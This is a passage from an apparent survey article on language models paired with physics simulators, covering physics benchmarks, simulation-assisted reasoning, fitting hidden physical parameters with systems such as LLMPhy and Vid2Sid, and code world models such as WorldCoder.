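GPT-3 answered that a heavier object falls faster, but models from 2025 rarely make such mistakes on written textbook problems. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,203 problems from a standard university textbook, five times each and without a simulator. It solved 96% of the problems that consisted only of text. In the chapters on motion, force, energy and momentum, which cover much the same physics as UTOPIA, its scores on such problems ranged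 from 94% to 100%. These problems are harder than UTOPIA's because most require a calculated answer, yet a simulator could raise the scores by at most a few percentage points.

The textbook is widely available, so o4-mini may have seen some of the problems in training. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion. The questions had never been online, so the chatbots could not have memorised the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 73% with its reasoning mode off and about 85% with it on, while first-year physics students averaged 62%.

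Most of the remaining errors involved pictures. Bralin and Rebello found that o4-mini's accuracy fell to 79% on problems with an image, and to 46% on those in the chapter on motion along a straight line, although it solved every text-only problem in that chapter. On one illustrated question about adding velocities, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off was wrong in all 30 attempts because it misread the drawing, while about 84% of students answered correctly. Tufino and colleagues found that the models usually applied the right physics to a wrong description of the scene. A simulator is little help with such errors, because the model will write the same wrong description into the scene file.

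Without a simulator, language models do much worse when several moving parts affect each other. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, joined blocks, pulleys and wedges into random systems, simulated them in MuJoCo and asked for quantities such as a block's speed after three seconds. They discarded questions whose answer stayed the same when they removed a part or glued a joint, so that a model could not answer correctly by ignoring part of the system. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, came within 5% of the simulated value on 14.8% of these questions, compared with 53.9% on problems from an Indian physics textbook.

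In principle, a model with access to MuJoCo could answer nearly all of these questions, since MuJoCo produced the answers. But Prabhudesai and colleagues report that their early attempts to give models the simulator as a tool failed, because the models often wrote scene code that did not run or that got the physics wrong. Mind's Eye had largely avoided this problem by using templates. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained models on the simulated questions. This raised the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 19.8% to 25.2% on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, with no simulator available during the test.

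Newer systems still struggle to write simulation code without a template. *WorldSolver* (2026) gives coding agents a prepared scene and asks them to write the solver, the part of a simulator that computes the motion. This is harder than filling in a scene file for MuJoCo, which already has a solver. Frontier agents had trouble producing code that ran, and more trouble getting the motion right. Errors in simulation code are also hard to catch by reading it. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) found that language models judging animation programs from their code alone accepted some that drew nothing or showed implausible motion. Judges that watched the resulting video were more reliable.

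### Questions that still benefit from simulation

*Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with recent models and harder questions. Each question is about a video of either bouncing balls or coloured liquids running down past sticks into containers. Some questions ask about a property, such as whether two liquids have the same density. Others ask what will happen next, or what would happen without one of the sticks. The models answered either with a simulation or by chain of thought, which means writing out their reasoning first.

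The simulator in this study is a video generator, a learned world model that produces images and has no explicit masses or forces. For a question about what would happen without a stick, an image model first erases the stick from the opening frame. The video generator then continues from that frame, and the vision-language model answers the question using the resulting video.

Simulation helped most with these hypothetical changes. On the liquid questions, it beat chain of thought by 10 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 with Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model. Chain of thought did better on questions about properties, by 27 points for the bouncing balls, probably because a generated video adds no evidence about a ball's material and may distort what the original showed. Neither method was consistently better at plain prediction, which is surprising because Davis and Marcus argue that simulation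 is best at prediction.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to choose the method from the question and the first frame. They had a model answer each training question five times with each method. If p_sim and p_cot are the shares of correct answers with simulation and with chain of thought, the network learns to predict

y = p_sim / (p_sim + p_cot)

If simulation answers a question correctly in four of five attempts and chain of thought in two of five, then y = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The system simulates when the predicted y exceeds 0.53, a threshold slightly above one half because simulation uses more resources. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system simulated 48% of the questions about hypothetical changes and 28% of those about properties, and it scored better overall than either method alone. Gemini 3 Pro could not make this choice itself. It nearly always answered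 no when the researchers asked whether a question needed a simulator, even for the kind of question where simulation helped it most.

Even with simulation, Gemini 3 Pro scored at most 54% on the questions about changed liquid scenes. It scored 54% when it interpreted the video with a low reasoning setting, and about 44% with a high one. The results show that simulation can still help a strong model, but the size of the gain might be quite different with a physics engine instead of the video generator.

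### Turning a trace into named events

Mind's Eye could reduce a simulation to one sentence because each question specified which quantity mattered. Often nobody knows beforehand which quantity will matter. A simulator's full record, or trace, gives the state of every object at every time step. A five-second simulation of ten objects with a time step of 0.005 seconds produces 30,000 position coordinates, and the one collision that explains the outcome may occupy only a few lines of the trace.

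Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, convert the trace into a list of named events, such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound", with the time and the objects involved. A short program called a detector finds each kind of event. The detector for a bounce, for example, looks for an object whose vertical velocity changes from negative to positive. A person or a language model chooses twelve event names for each environment, and a language model then writes many candidate detectors for each name. An evolutionary search keeps the better candidates and has the model vary them. Each candidate's score is

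score = ρ + η − λ − ψ

Here ρ measures whether simulations with similar motion also receive similar annotations, and η measures how much the detector differs from those already in the library. λ and ψ penalize long and slow programs. The method needs no recordings with labeled bounces, but the score also doesn't measure whether a "bounce" detector responds to bounces. A later step partly makes up for this by combining detectors from ten separate searches and adjusting their weights according to how well a language model can match the resulting descriptions to pictures of the right simulation. Memery and Subr acknowledge that a detector can score well and still be physically inaccurate.

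Researchers tested the annotations on three simulated games. In PHYRE, the model places a ball so that two other objects end up touching. In I-PHYRE, it removes objects at chosen times to make a ball fall out of the scene. In PoolTool, it chooses a shot to pot the 9-ball. The model had ten attempts at each task. After an attempt, it received either images of what had happened or the list of events, along with a picture of the starting position.

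| Model | Feedback | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | PoolTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 2B | Images | 8.1% | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 2B | Named events | 9.3% | 36.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | Images | 13.2% | 45.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | Named events | 22.2% | 55.5% | 86.5% |

The table gives results for event names that people chose. Names from a language model worked about as well in PHYRE and PoolTool but somewhat less well in I-PHYRE. In PoolTool, the 2-billion-weight model with named events did better than the 27-billion-weight model with images. This resembles the small-model result in Mind's Eye but is stronger evidence that the model used the simulation, because a list of events from a failed shot does not include instructions for the next one. In PHYRE, the small model's gain is well within the variation between runs.

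The event lists were also much shorter than images, taking 964 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) to describe a pool shot, compared with 5,505. One hundred people who watched the simulations also rated the event-based descriptions as more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, wrote fairly good detectors without the evolutionary search. Another Qwen model succeeded at 73% of pool tasks with these detectors, compared with 81% with those from the search.

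Memery and Subr compare named events with images, so these scores do not show how much better the events are than the raw numbers. Their detectors also work only in the environment the search produced them for, so a new game needs a new library.

### Separating the set-up from the calculation

In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to improve physics answers without a simulator. They train a vision-language model to describe the physical system, including its objects, forces and constraints, before calculating. In one of their examples, a model confuses a cylinder's diameter with its radius, so it gets the lever arm of a force wrong, and every later step is wrong however careful the algebra. In a sample of 500 responses, a large share of the errors involved a wrong or incomplete set-up of the problem.

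The model first trains on worked solutions in which another language model has written the set-up separately. It then practises on problems, with rewards for a correct answer, the right format and meeting 8 to 12 criteria, some of which concern the set-up. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models by reinforcement learning without the separate set-up.

On PhysReason, a set of illustrated physics problems, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL scored 13.3% before training, 17.3% after ordinary training and 22.9% after training with the separate set-up. The stronger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.0% after ordinary training and 53.3% after training with the separate set-up, but it did slightly better with the separate set-up on three of the other four tests. When Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was correct, the separate set-up helped every model on every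 test. Writing out the set-up seems to help weaker models most, perhaps because stronger ones already do something similar.

The language model would set up the problem, and the simulator would do the calculation. This would help little with textbook problems, where recent models calculate well and often go wrong by misreading the scene. It would be more useful for coupled pulleys or a ball among many obstacles, where the calculation is difficult. In either case, a single simulation is unlikely to reveal a mistake in the set-up, such as a cylinder with the wrong radius.

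## Recovering hidden physical parameters

Comparing a simulation with an observed motion can expose mistakes that a single run would not, such as a wrong friction value. To test whether a language model can correct such mistakes, researchers choose the friction and damping, generate a motion in a simulator, and give the model only the motion. Because they know the true values, they can measure separately how well the model's simulation matches the motion and how close its parameters are to the truth. However, the same engine usually generates the original motion and runs the model's simulation. In that case an exact match is always possible, which is not guaranteed with a real scene.

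### Landing the third bounce

An early experiment, by Memery and colleagues in 2023, set a target instead of hiding true values. As described earlier, the language model chose a launch height h and a horizontal speed v so that a ball's third bounce would land within 1 m of a point 50 m away. Many answers are correct. The ball falls for t = √(2h/g) seconds before its first bounce and keeps 0.9 of its velocity at each bounce. The second flight therefore lasts 2 × 0.9 × t at 0.9 of the original horizontal speed, and the third lasts 2 × 0.9² × t at 0.9² of it. On flat ground, the third bounce is at

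x₃ = vt(1 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 3.93vt

A launch from 5 m at 12.6 m/s lands on target, and so does one from 20 m at 6.3 m/s.

The models either gave one answer after writing out their reasoning, or went through up to five rounds of simulation and self-critique. Some prompts also included one or two of the same model's earlier successes at other distances. The table shows the average distance from the target over about 1,000 trials.

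| Model and ground | No simulator, no examples | No simulator, two examples | Simulator, no examples | Simulator, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, flat | 19.2 m | 16.4 m | 20.2 m | 15.4 m |
| GPT-3.5, wavy | 37.0 m | 40.2 m | 42.2 m | 29.1 m |
| PaLM-2, flat | 34.8 m | 22.4 m | 24.2 m | 15.0 m |
| PaLM-2, wavy | 32.1 m | 37.5 m | 31.7 m | 27.1 m |

Without examples, the simulator did not help GPT-3.5, and the model's error on wavy ground rose from 37.0 to 42.2 m. With two examples, the simulator cut the model's error on wavy ground from 40.2 to 29.1 m. Google's PaLM-2 benefited on flat ground even without examples. The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because the models had up to five attempts with it and only one without it.

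Even the best average error was 15 m, far outside the 1 m tolerance. In a harder test, the models had to set five numbers for a shot in three-dimensional pool. The best success rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.4% for the same model without simulation feedback and 0.4% for random shots. These models were from 2023, and the newer models in Memery and Subr's experiments did far better at pool.

### The two searches in LLMPhy

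LLMPhy, which Cherian and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, looks for parameters that are actually hidden. In its main task, a pusher hits a round tray carrying bottles, wine glasses and martini glasses, and the system must predict which objects will stay upright. It receives a video of one push and pictures of a new arrangement that will be pushed differently. Objects of the same kind have the same physical properties in both, so the system can learn these properties from the video and apply them to the new arrangement.

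Phase 1 estimates the properties. Each kind of object has an unknown sliding friction, stiffness, damping and rotational inertia, which makes twelve unknown numbers for three kinds. The masses are known. If Φ stands for all twelve numbers and τ for the objects' positions over time, the goal is

Φ* = argmin over Φ of ‖τ_simulated(Φ) − τ_observed‖²

where "argmin" means the value of Φ that makes the squared distance smallest. The prompt contains the observed positions at intervals of 0.2 seconds, along with a sample program and the motion it produces. The language model writes a similar program with its own estimates for MuJoCo to run. The loop continues for up to 30 rounds, or until the error drops below 0.1, and the system keeps the estimates with the lowest error.

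Phase 2 reconstructs the new arrangement. A vision-language model writes a program that gives every object a type, a colour and a place on a three-by-three grid. The simulator draws this layout, Ψ, and ordinary code compares the drawing with the given picture:

Ψ* = argmax over Ψ of PSNR(drawing(Ψ), picture)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 log₁₀(M²/E), where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the mean squared difference between the two images. A higher value means a closer match, so the search has to maximise it. Cherian and colleagues' formula minimises it instead, evidently by mistake, since their procedure stops once the PSNR exceeds 45 decibels. At that level, the typical pixel is off by about 0.6% of the full brightness range. Phase 2 has up to five rounds. Its feedback also lists the colours of misplaced objects, which another vision-language model identifies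 from an image of the differences.

The simulator then simulates the new push using the estimated properties and layout, and the objects' final positions determine the answer. An object counts as upright if it has tilted by less than 45 degrees.

Phase 1 could in principle use any search method, but a language model has the advantage that it can use the variables' names. Cherian and colleagues also instruct it not to adjust values beyond their first significant digit, which leaves fewer combinations to try. Including the whole record of earlier attempts in the prompt also seems to help. On ten extra problems with five kinds of objects, the full system scored 56.4% with the whole record and 51.1% with only the latest attempt.

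The researchers built three datasets. TraySim contains 100 simulated tray problems with five to nine objects each. CLEVRER-LLMPhy uses spheres and cubes in PyBullet, with unknown mass, sliding friction, rolling friction and restitution, and the task is to predict which objects will collide after one sphere starts to move. In Real-TraySim, a robot pushes a real tray of boxes at 0.1 to 0.4 m/s in front of a camera. The team has released the TraySim data, the prompts and the core code.

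### Scores on the simulated scenes

Each TraySim question gives five objects, and the score is the overlap between the predicted and true sets of objects that stay upright. If a bottle and a wine glass stay upright but the system names only the bottle, it scores one half. Cherian and colleagues tested the two phases separately by giving the system the true layout or the true properties.

| Source of the properties | Source of the layout | Score |
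|---|---|---|
| Random values | True layout | 50.8% ± 8.1 |
| Best of 30 random combinations | True layout | 72.0% ± 3.5 |
| CMA-ES | True layout | 75.8% ± 4.4 |
| LLMPhy with Gemma 3 | True layout | 77.3% ± 5.1 |
| LLMPhy with o1-mini | True layout | 77.5% ± 3.2 |
| LLMPhy with Phi-4 | True layout | 79.8% ± 3.1 |
| True properties | GPT-4.1 | 68.3% ± 2.3 |
| Bayesian optimisation | GPT-4o | 59.6% ± 2.9 |
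| CMA-ES | GPT-4o | 59.7% ± 3.7 |
| LLMPhy with o1-mini | GPT-4o | 62.0% ± 2.1 |
| LLMPhy with o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 66.3% ± 3.5 |

Six people who watched the videos and predicted the outcomes scored 54.2%. GPT-4o scored 32.1% when it answered from the pictures, without the video or a simulator. All the complete systems did better than both, including those that used an ordinary optimiser to find the properties. This is good evidence that fitting a simulator to the video helps, whichever search method is used.

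Errors in reading the layout lowered the score more than errors in estimating the properties. With the true layout and properties, the simulator would reproduce the answer almost perfectly. With the true properties and GPT-4.1's layout, the score was only 68.3%, because GPT-4.1 got the colour, type and position all correct for just two thirds of the objects. Replacing the true properties with o3-mini's estimates lowered the score by only two more points. A better vision model would therefore have improved the complete system far more than a better search for friction values.

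On CLEVRER-LLMPhy with the true layout, LLMPhy scored 97.2%, Bayesian optimisation 91.7% and CMA-ES 85.2%. These gaps are larger, but the dataset is small. The main text lists 35 problems, while the appendix describes 10 plus another 15. LLMPhy's answers were exactly right 88.9% of the time and those from the two optimisers 77.8%. These percentages match eight and seven problems out of nine, so LLMPhy's lead may come from very few problems. The figures for random parameters also contain an error, since 81.0% of answers cannot be exactly right when the average overlap is 67.0%. If Cherian and colleagues swapped the two numbers, random parameters already scored 81.0%, and the task is a rather weak test of which method found the right parameters.

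### Comparing the language model with ordinary optimisers

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a standard black-box optimisation method. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell curve over all the parameters and runs each one in the simulator. It then shifts and reshapes the curve towards the candidates with the lowest errors, and draws again. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the errors so far, then tries a candidate whose predicted error is low or very uncertain. Both methods use only the parameter values and the resulting errors, so swapping the names of friction and damping would not affect the search.

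On the 100 main TraySim problems, Cherian and colleagues report scores as far apart as 66.3% for LLMPhy and 59.7% for CMA-ES. However, LLMPhy used GPT-4.1 to read the layout in that comparison, while CMA-ES used the weaker GPT-4o. When both used GPT-4o, LLMPhy scored 62.0% and CMA-ES 59.7%. When both had the true layout, LLMPhy led by 1.5 to 4 points, depending on the language model. The error ranges overlap in all these like-for-like comparisons. LLMPhy scored higher each time, so it may well have a small advantage, but the results are not enough to establish one. The gap was wider on the ten extra problems with five kinds of objects, where LLMPhy scored 56.4% and CMA-ES 39.5%, but ten problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

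The small budget also favours the language model. All the methods had the same number of iterations, at most 30. The usual batch size for CMA-ES is 4 + 3 ln d for d parameters, or 11 candidates for the twelve unknowns here. If one iteration means one simulator run, CMA-ES had fewer than three batches to adapt its search. With 100 iterations, CMA-ES reached 60.7% and Bayesian optimisation 61.0%, and neither improved further. If GPT-4o read the layout in those runs, which is unclear, LLMPhy's comparable score was 62.0%, about one point higher.

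Engineers who use ordinary optimisers usually allow more than 30 runs. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) uses CMA-ES to estimate properties such as the inertia and joint friction of mobile robots. *PaletteSim* (2026) uses a related technique, the cross-entropy method, to fit its simulator to recordings of a walking robot, and allows 80 rounds of 640 candidates. That is 51,200 candidates, too many for a language model to propose individually.

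LLMPhy is slow to generate proposals. OpenAI's models took up to a minute per round. The open models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 took five to ten minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, so twenty rounds would take 100 to 200 minutes for a single tray. Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary optimisers need much less computing. They found that OpenAI's o1 reduced the error fastest at first, but CMA-ES eventually reached a lower error.

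A language model is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when each simulation takes so much computation that only a few dozen can be run. A tray simulation of 200 short steps takes little enough computation to be run many more times than that.

The data were also unusually clean. In TraySim and CLEVRER-LLMPhy, the observed positions came directly from the simulator, so there was no tracking software that might lose track of a glass hidden behind a bottle. Cherian and colleagues tested poorer feedback by adding random noise to the reported errors in the ten problems with five kinds of objects. LLMPhy's score with the true layout fell from 72.5% to 67.2%. Bayesian optimisation scored 71.0% on the same problems without noise.

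### Matching motion with wrong parameters

TraySim's true values are known, so the estimates can be checked against them. Cherian and colleagues drew each property at random from a fixed range. The table gives each method's average error. The last column gives the error from always guessing the middle of the range, assuming every value in it was equally likely.

| Property | Range | LLMPhy | CMA-ES | Bayesian optimisation | Middle of the range |
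|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding friction | 0.1 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Inertia | 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Stiffness | 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Damping | 0 to 10 | 2.87 | 2.67 | 3.37 | 2.5 |

LLMPhy had the lowest error of the three methods on three properties, and CMA-ES had the lowest on damping. But guessing the middle of the range would have given a lower error than any of them on every property. LLMPhy's errors are close to the average difference between two random draws from the same range, which is 0.30 for friction and 0.33 for inertia and stiffness. This evidence doesn't clearly show that any of the methods recovered the hidden parameters.

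Yet LLMPhy's estimates predicted which objects would fall much better than random values did (77.5% versus 50.8% with o1-mini). The likely explanation is poor identifiability, meaning that many combinations of friction, stiffness, damping and inertia give nearly the same motion. A search can therefore find a combination that works without getting any individual value right. A combination that reproduces one push may also predict another fairly well, which is all TraySim requires. The comparison has no baseline that always uses the middle values, which would show how much of the score depends on fitting.

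The experiment with the real tray shows the same problem more plainly. One of the boxes weighs about 18 grams. Cherian and colleagues report these estimates from a recorded push:

| Method | Mass | Friction | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.76 | 0.31 | 19.9 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 49.1 | 0.29 | 12 |
| LLMPhy with GPT-4o | 8.7 | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| LLMPhy with o1 | 12.0 | 0.40 | 7.0 |

All the methods matched the recorded motion about equally well. Their friction estimates are similar, but the largest mass estimate is 65 times the smallest. As with the sliding block, mass has little effect on how a light box slides, so a search that only minimizes the error can return almost any mass. The language models came closer to the true mass, probably because they could draw on general knowledge of roughly what a small cardboard box weighs, though even o1's estimate was a third too low. LLMPhy's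 estimates also gave more accurate predictions for pushes at other speeds. General knowledge may therefore be most useful for parameters that the observations don't determine.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vid2Sid*, found stronger evidence for this idea. Their system shows Gemini 2.5 Pro two videos of the same movement, one simulated and one from the robot, and asks it to explain the difference and suggest new parameters. They tested it on a robotic finger in MuJoCo and a soft silicone tentacle in PyElastica, a simulator for flexible rods, with four unknown parameters each. When a second simulation with known parameters replaced the robot, Gemini's estimates after ten rounds were off by an average of 8.7% for the finger and 12.4% for the tentacle. Five other search methods, including CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation, were off by 28% to 99%.

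The tentacle example shows that wrong parameters can still produce motion that looks right. In its best run, Bayesian optimisation estimated a stiffness of 4.1 megapascals and a density of 3,110 kg/m³, when the true values were 2.1 and 1,665. Both estimates are nearly double the true values, but their ratio is within about 5% of the truth, and the speed at which an elastic rod swings back depends mainly on that ratio. On movements that none of the methods had seen, the average error was 8.9 pixels with Gemini's parameters and 10.0 with those from Bayesian optimisation, a small difference given how much the results varied.

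These results deserve some caution, because Qiu and colleagues used only one set of true values for each robot and three starting points. The true values were also fairly near the middle of the allowed ranges, so always guessing the middle would have given an average error of about 16% for the finger and 27% for the tentacle, better than any of the ordinary methods. Ten rounds were evidently too few for most of those methods to make much progress. Gemini beat the middle guess on both robots, whereas in TraySim no method beat the middle guess on average.

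On the real robots, Gemini's advantage mostly disappeared. Its average error on new movements was 10.9 pixels for the finger, compared with 12.1 for the best ordinary method, but one of its three runs had an error of 19.5. CMA-ES did slightly better than Gemini on the tentacle in air, and Bayesian optimisation did slightly better under water. Qiu and colleagues attribute the similar results under water to the simulator's simplified model of drag, which no choice of parameters can correct.

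### Good directions and poor step sizes

Qiu and colleagues conclude that Gemini is good at recognising what is wrong but poor at judging how much to change, especially near the end of the search. Only 52% of its suggestions reduced the error. In one round with the finger, Gemini identified the simulated finger as slow and heavily damped, and reduced friction from 143 to 25 and damping from 190 to 30, which cut the error from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels. In another run, it correctly identified that the finger overshot, but raised the damping and inertia too far, and the error doubled.

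Video did not always help either. Without it, the error on new movements rose by 66% for the finger but fell by 38% for the tentacle. The tracking software located the tentacle less precisely, and the effects of its stiffness are harder to see than a finger moving too slowly.

In a later system, a language model suggests the direction and an ordinary search decides how far to go. Qiu, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Swim2Real*, used it to fit 16 parameters of a simulated robotic fish to recordings of the real one. If θ is the best set of parameters so far and θ′ is the model's suggestion, the system tries

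θ + α(θ′ − θ), with α = 1, then ½, then ¼

and accepts the first that reduces the error. If a suggestion doubles the damping and makes the match worse, the search next tries raising it by half. Nearly half of the accepted changes came from these shorter steps.

This design allowed an unusually direct test of whether the model's physical knowledge matters. Qiu and colleagues compared the model's suggestions with random directions and with scrambled versions of the suggestions. Scrambling kept the sizes of the changes, relative to each parameter's range, but assigned them to the wrong parameters and randomly reversed some, so an increase in tail damping might become a reduction in drag. If the model had no information about which parameter caused which fault, the scrambled suggestions should have worked as well as the originals.

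The experiments compared methods by the lowest error found so far, averaged over all 40 simulator runs. A first study with 15 starting points favoured the model's suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then preregistered their analysis and repeated the experiment with 50 new starting points, 41 of which all three methods completed. The original suggestions had an average error 63 mm lower than random directions and 53 mm lower than scrambled suggestions. They beat the scrambled suggestions from 32 of the 41 starting points, and a second language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gave similar results. These results are much better evidence than the TraySim scores that language models know something useful about named parameters.

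Language models do not necessarily find better parameters in the end. In the 15-start study, the average error after 40 runs was 59.9 mm with the language model, 60.8 mm with Bayesian optimisation and 54.7 mm with the better of two versions of CMA-ES. The language model's main advantage was that it reached a low error sooner. Averaged over the whole search, its error was 93.5 mm, compared with 114.2 mm for Bayesian optimisation and 124.7 mm for that version of CMA-ES. Each simulator run took about 13 seconds on one processor core, so an ordinary optimiser could do 40 more in less than nine minutes. Nobody knows the true parameters of the real fish, and Qiu and colleagues say that their method finds values that match its swimming without identifying the correct ones.

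### Leaving the numbers to another method

Some researchers had already used language models as general-purpose optimisers, without physics. According to Cherian and colleagues, Yang and colleagues showed that prompting alone can find good solutions to small problems, and Nie and colleagues found that the quality of the feedback matters. A single error value shows only that a guess was bad. Some simulators can also calculate the slope of the error, which shows which way to change the guess and roughly how far.

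These are differentiable simulators, and gradSim is a well-known example from 2021. For the sliding block, the distance is d = v²/(2μg), so its slope with respect to friction is −d/μ. At the first guess of μ = 0.2, the block slides 0.51 m too far and the slope is −5.1 m per unit of friction. Dividing 0.51 by 5.1 gives an estimated correction of 0.10, which raises μ to 0.30. Two more steps give 0.375 and 0.398, close to the true value of 0.4. With twelve unknowns, a differentiable simulator can calculate the slopes for all of them together. GradSim also draws the scene with a differentiable renderer, so it can calculate how the pixels of a video change with mass or friction.

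Gradient-based fitting does not require a language model, but it does require a simulator that provides gradients. Cherian and colleagues chose a gradient-free method so that it would work with any physics engine, and Qiu, Zhang and colleagues point out that PyElastica, like many simulators, does not provide gradients. Gradients also do not solve the identifiability problem. If mass has no effect on the motion, the gradient with respect to mass is zero and the estimate stays at its starting value. LLMPhy and the two systems from Qiu's group have not been tested against a gradient-based method on the same scenes, so it is unclear how they would compare where gradients are available.

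A different division of the work gives the language model the description of the scene and leaves all the numbers to an optimiser. In one such system, by Ma and colleagues, a language model writes physical laws and a differentiable simulator fits their constants. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, apply the idea to questions about videos. Their agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the objects and decides whether each is rigid, soft or liquid. The cross-entropy method then fits the parameters. It draws many candidates from a bell curve, keeps the few with the lowest errors, and moves the curve's centre μ towards their average μ̂:

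μ_new = αμ + (1 − α)μ̂

For example, if α = 0.5 and the best candidates have an average friction of 0.4, the centre of the curve moves from 0.2 to 0.3. The curve also narrows as the best candidates get closer together.

If the simulation still does not match the video after fitting, the agent can revise its description. In one example, the agent had described an object as rigid, a mistake that adjusting friction could not have corrected. It replaced the rigid object with a soft one after seeing the object change shape.

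Zeng and colleagues measured how much the fitting matters on 435 questions about colliding objects from CLEVRER, an established set of simulated videos. The system answered 82.8% correctly with the cross-entropy method and 43.4% with random search, using the same number of simulator runs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 42.1% when given the objects' positions and tracks but no simulation, so a badly fitted simulator was hardly better than none. The researchers did not test a version in which Gemini chose the parameter values itself, which would show whether its physical knowledge can make up for far fewer runs.

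## Programs that state the laws of an environment

Adjusting parameters cannot fix a simulator whose laws are wrong, as with the simplified drag model in Qiu and colleagues' underwater tests. The program itself has to change, and a language model can write the code for the laws too, producing a code world model.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, contrasts this approach with asking the language model to predict every next state. A program gives the same answer each time, people can read it, and it runs far faster. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) timed both methods on a simulated cart that balances a pole. GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 seconds to predict a step, and the program took 0.00005 seconds. Speed matters because a planner may try thousands of steps before it chooses one action.

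Most of the evidence comes from grid worlds and games, whose rules usually fit into a few hundred lines of code. Language models have had much less success writing programs that simulate bodies that swing, bend and collide.

### From recorded transitions to a program

A transition is a record of a state, an action and the state that followed, usually with the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode ended. Most systems turn transitions into a program in roughly this way:

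1. An agent collects transitions by acting at random, by copying a demonstration or by attempting the task.
2. The language model reads some of them, often along with a description of the environment, and writes a function that computes the next state and the reward.
3. Ordinary code runs the function on the recorded transitions and compares its predictions with the record.
4. The failures go into the next prompt, and the language model repairs the function. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until every test passes or the budget of calls runs out.
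5. In the more careful studies, a second test uses held-out transitions, which the language model never saw.
6. A planner, which is an ordinary search algorithm, tries sequences of actions inside the program and picks the most rewarding one.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, makes a convenient example. Suppose that the language model has seen a few moves along one row and has written this function, in which positions are column numbers and a move is +1 or −1:

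```
def step(player, box, walls, move):
    target = player + move
    if target in walls:
        return player, box
    if target == box:
        box = box + move
    return target, box
```

In the next recorded transition, the player is in column 2, the box is in column 3, there is a wall in column 4 and the move is +1. The function predicts that the player ends up in column 3 and the box in column 4, inside the wall. In the record, nothing moved. The prompt now contains the input, the wrong prediction and the true result, and the language model adds a check:

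```
    if target == box:
        if box + move in walls:
            return player, box
        box = box + move
```

The function now fits all the data, but it would still be wrong on a level with two boxes. Extended in the obvious way, it would check only for walls, so if the player pushed one box against the other, it would move the first box into the second one's square. No transition from a one-box level could reveal this mistake. A language model that recognised the game would probably include the missing check anyway, which is helpful but makes it hard to tell how much the system learned from its data.

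### Exploring before the first reward

An agent that gathers its own data has a problem at the start. If it has never earned a reward, a program that returns zero for every action fits the data perfectly and gives the planner nothing to aim for. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, therefore set two conditions:

- Fit: the program reproduces every recorded transition and reward.
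- Optimism: according to the program, some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to the goal and earns a positive reward.

Suppose the agent must open a door with a key it has not yet found. The optimism condition might favour a program that gives a reward for touching the key. The real environment may well give no such reward, but the planner will send the agent to the key to collect it, and the transitions from that trip will correct the program.

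Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how long such exploration can last. The agent needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions to reach the goal. D is the largest number of steps that separates any two states. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one is independent of the rest, meaning that some candidate program explains all the others and gets that one wrong. Each optimistic plan either succeeds or produces a new counterexample within D steps, and the agent can meet at most K counterexamples before its last, successful trip. If D is 20 and K is 5, the limit is 120 actions. The proof assumes a perfect planner and a program that always meets both conditions, and a language model cannot guarantee the second of these.

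In Sokoban, the agent used GPT-4 to build a working program from its first 50 actions. It then solved basic levels, including some with more boxes than it had practised on. A language model that chose each move directly solved only 15% of basic levels, and conventional reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The optimism condition made little difference in Sokoban, because random moves there often earn small rewards. In AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as heating food, the agent earned no reward without the condition. With it, the agent typically solved a task in the first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps.

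A program also makes it easy to change goals. In a series of small grid games, when the instruction changed to "open the door", the agent kept its rules about keys and doors and only had to write a new reward function. Simply asking GPT-4 for that function worked surprisingly badly, but checking that the goal was reachable under the new function caught many of its mistakes.

The longest programs GPT-4 wrote in these experiments had a little over 250 lines, which is short by current standards. A stronger language model would write better code, but it would still need a reason to explore before it had received any reward.

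### Searching among candidate programs

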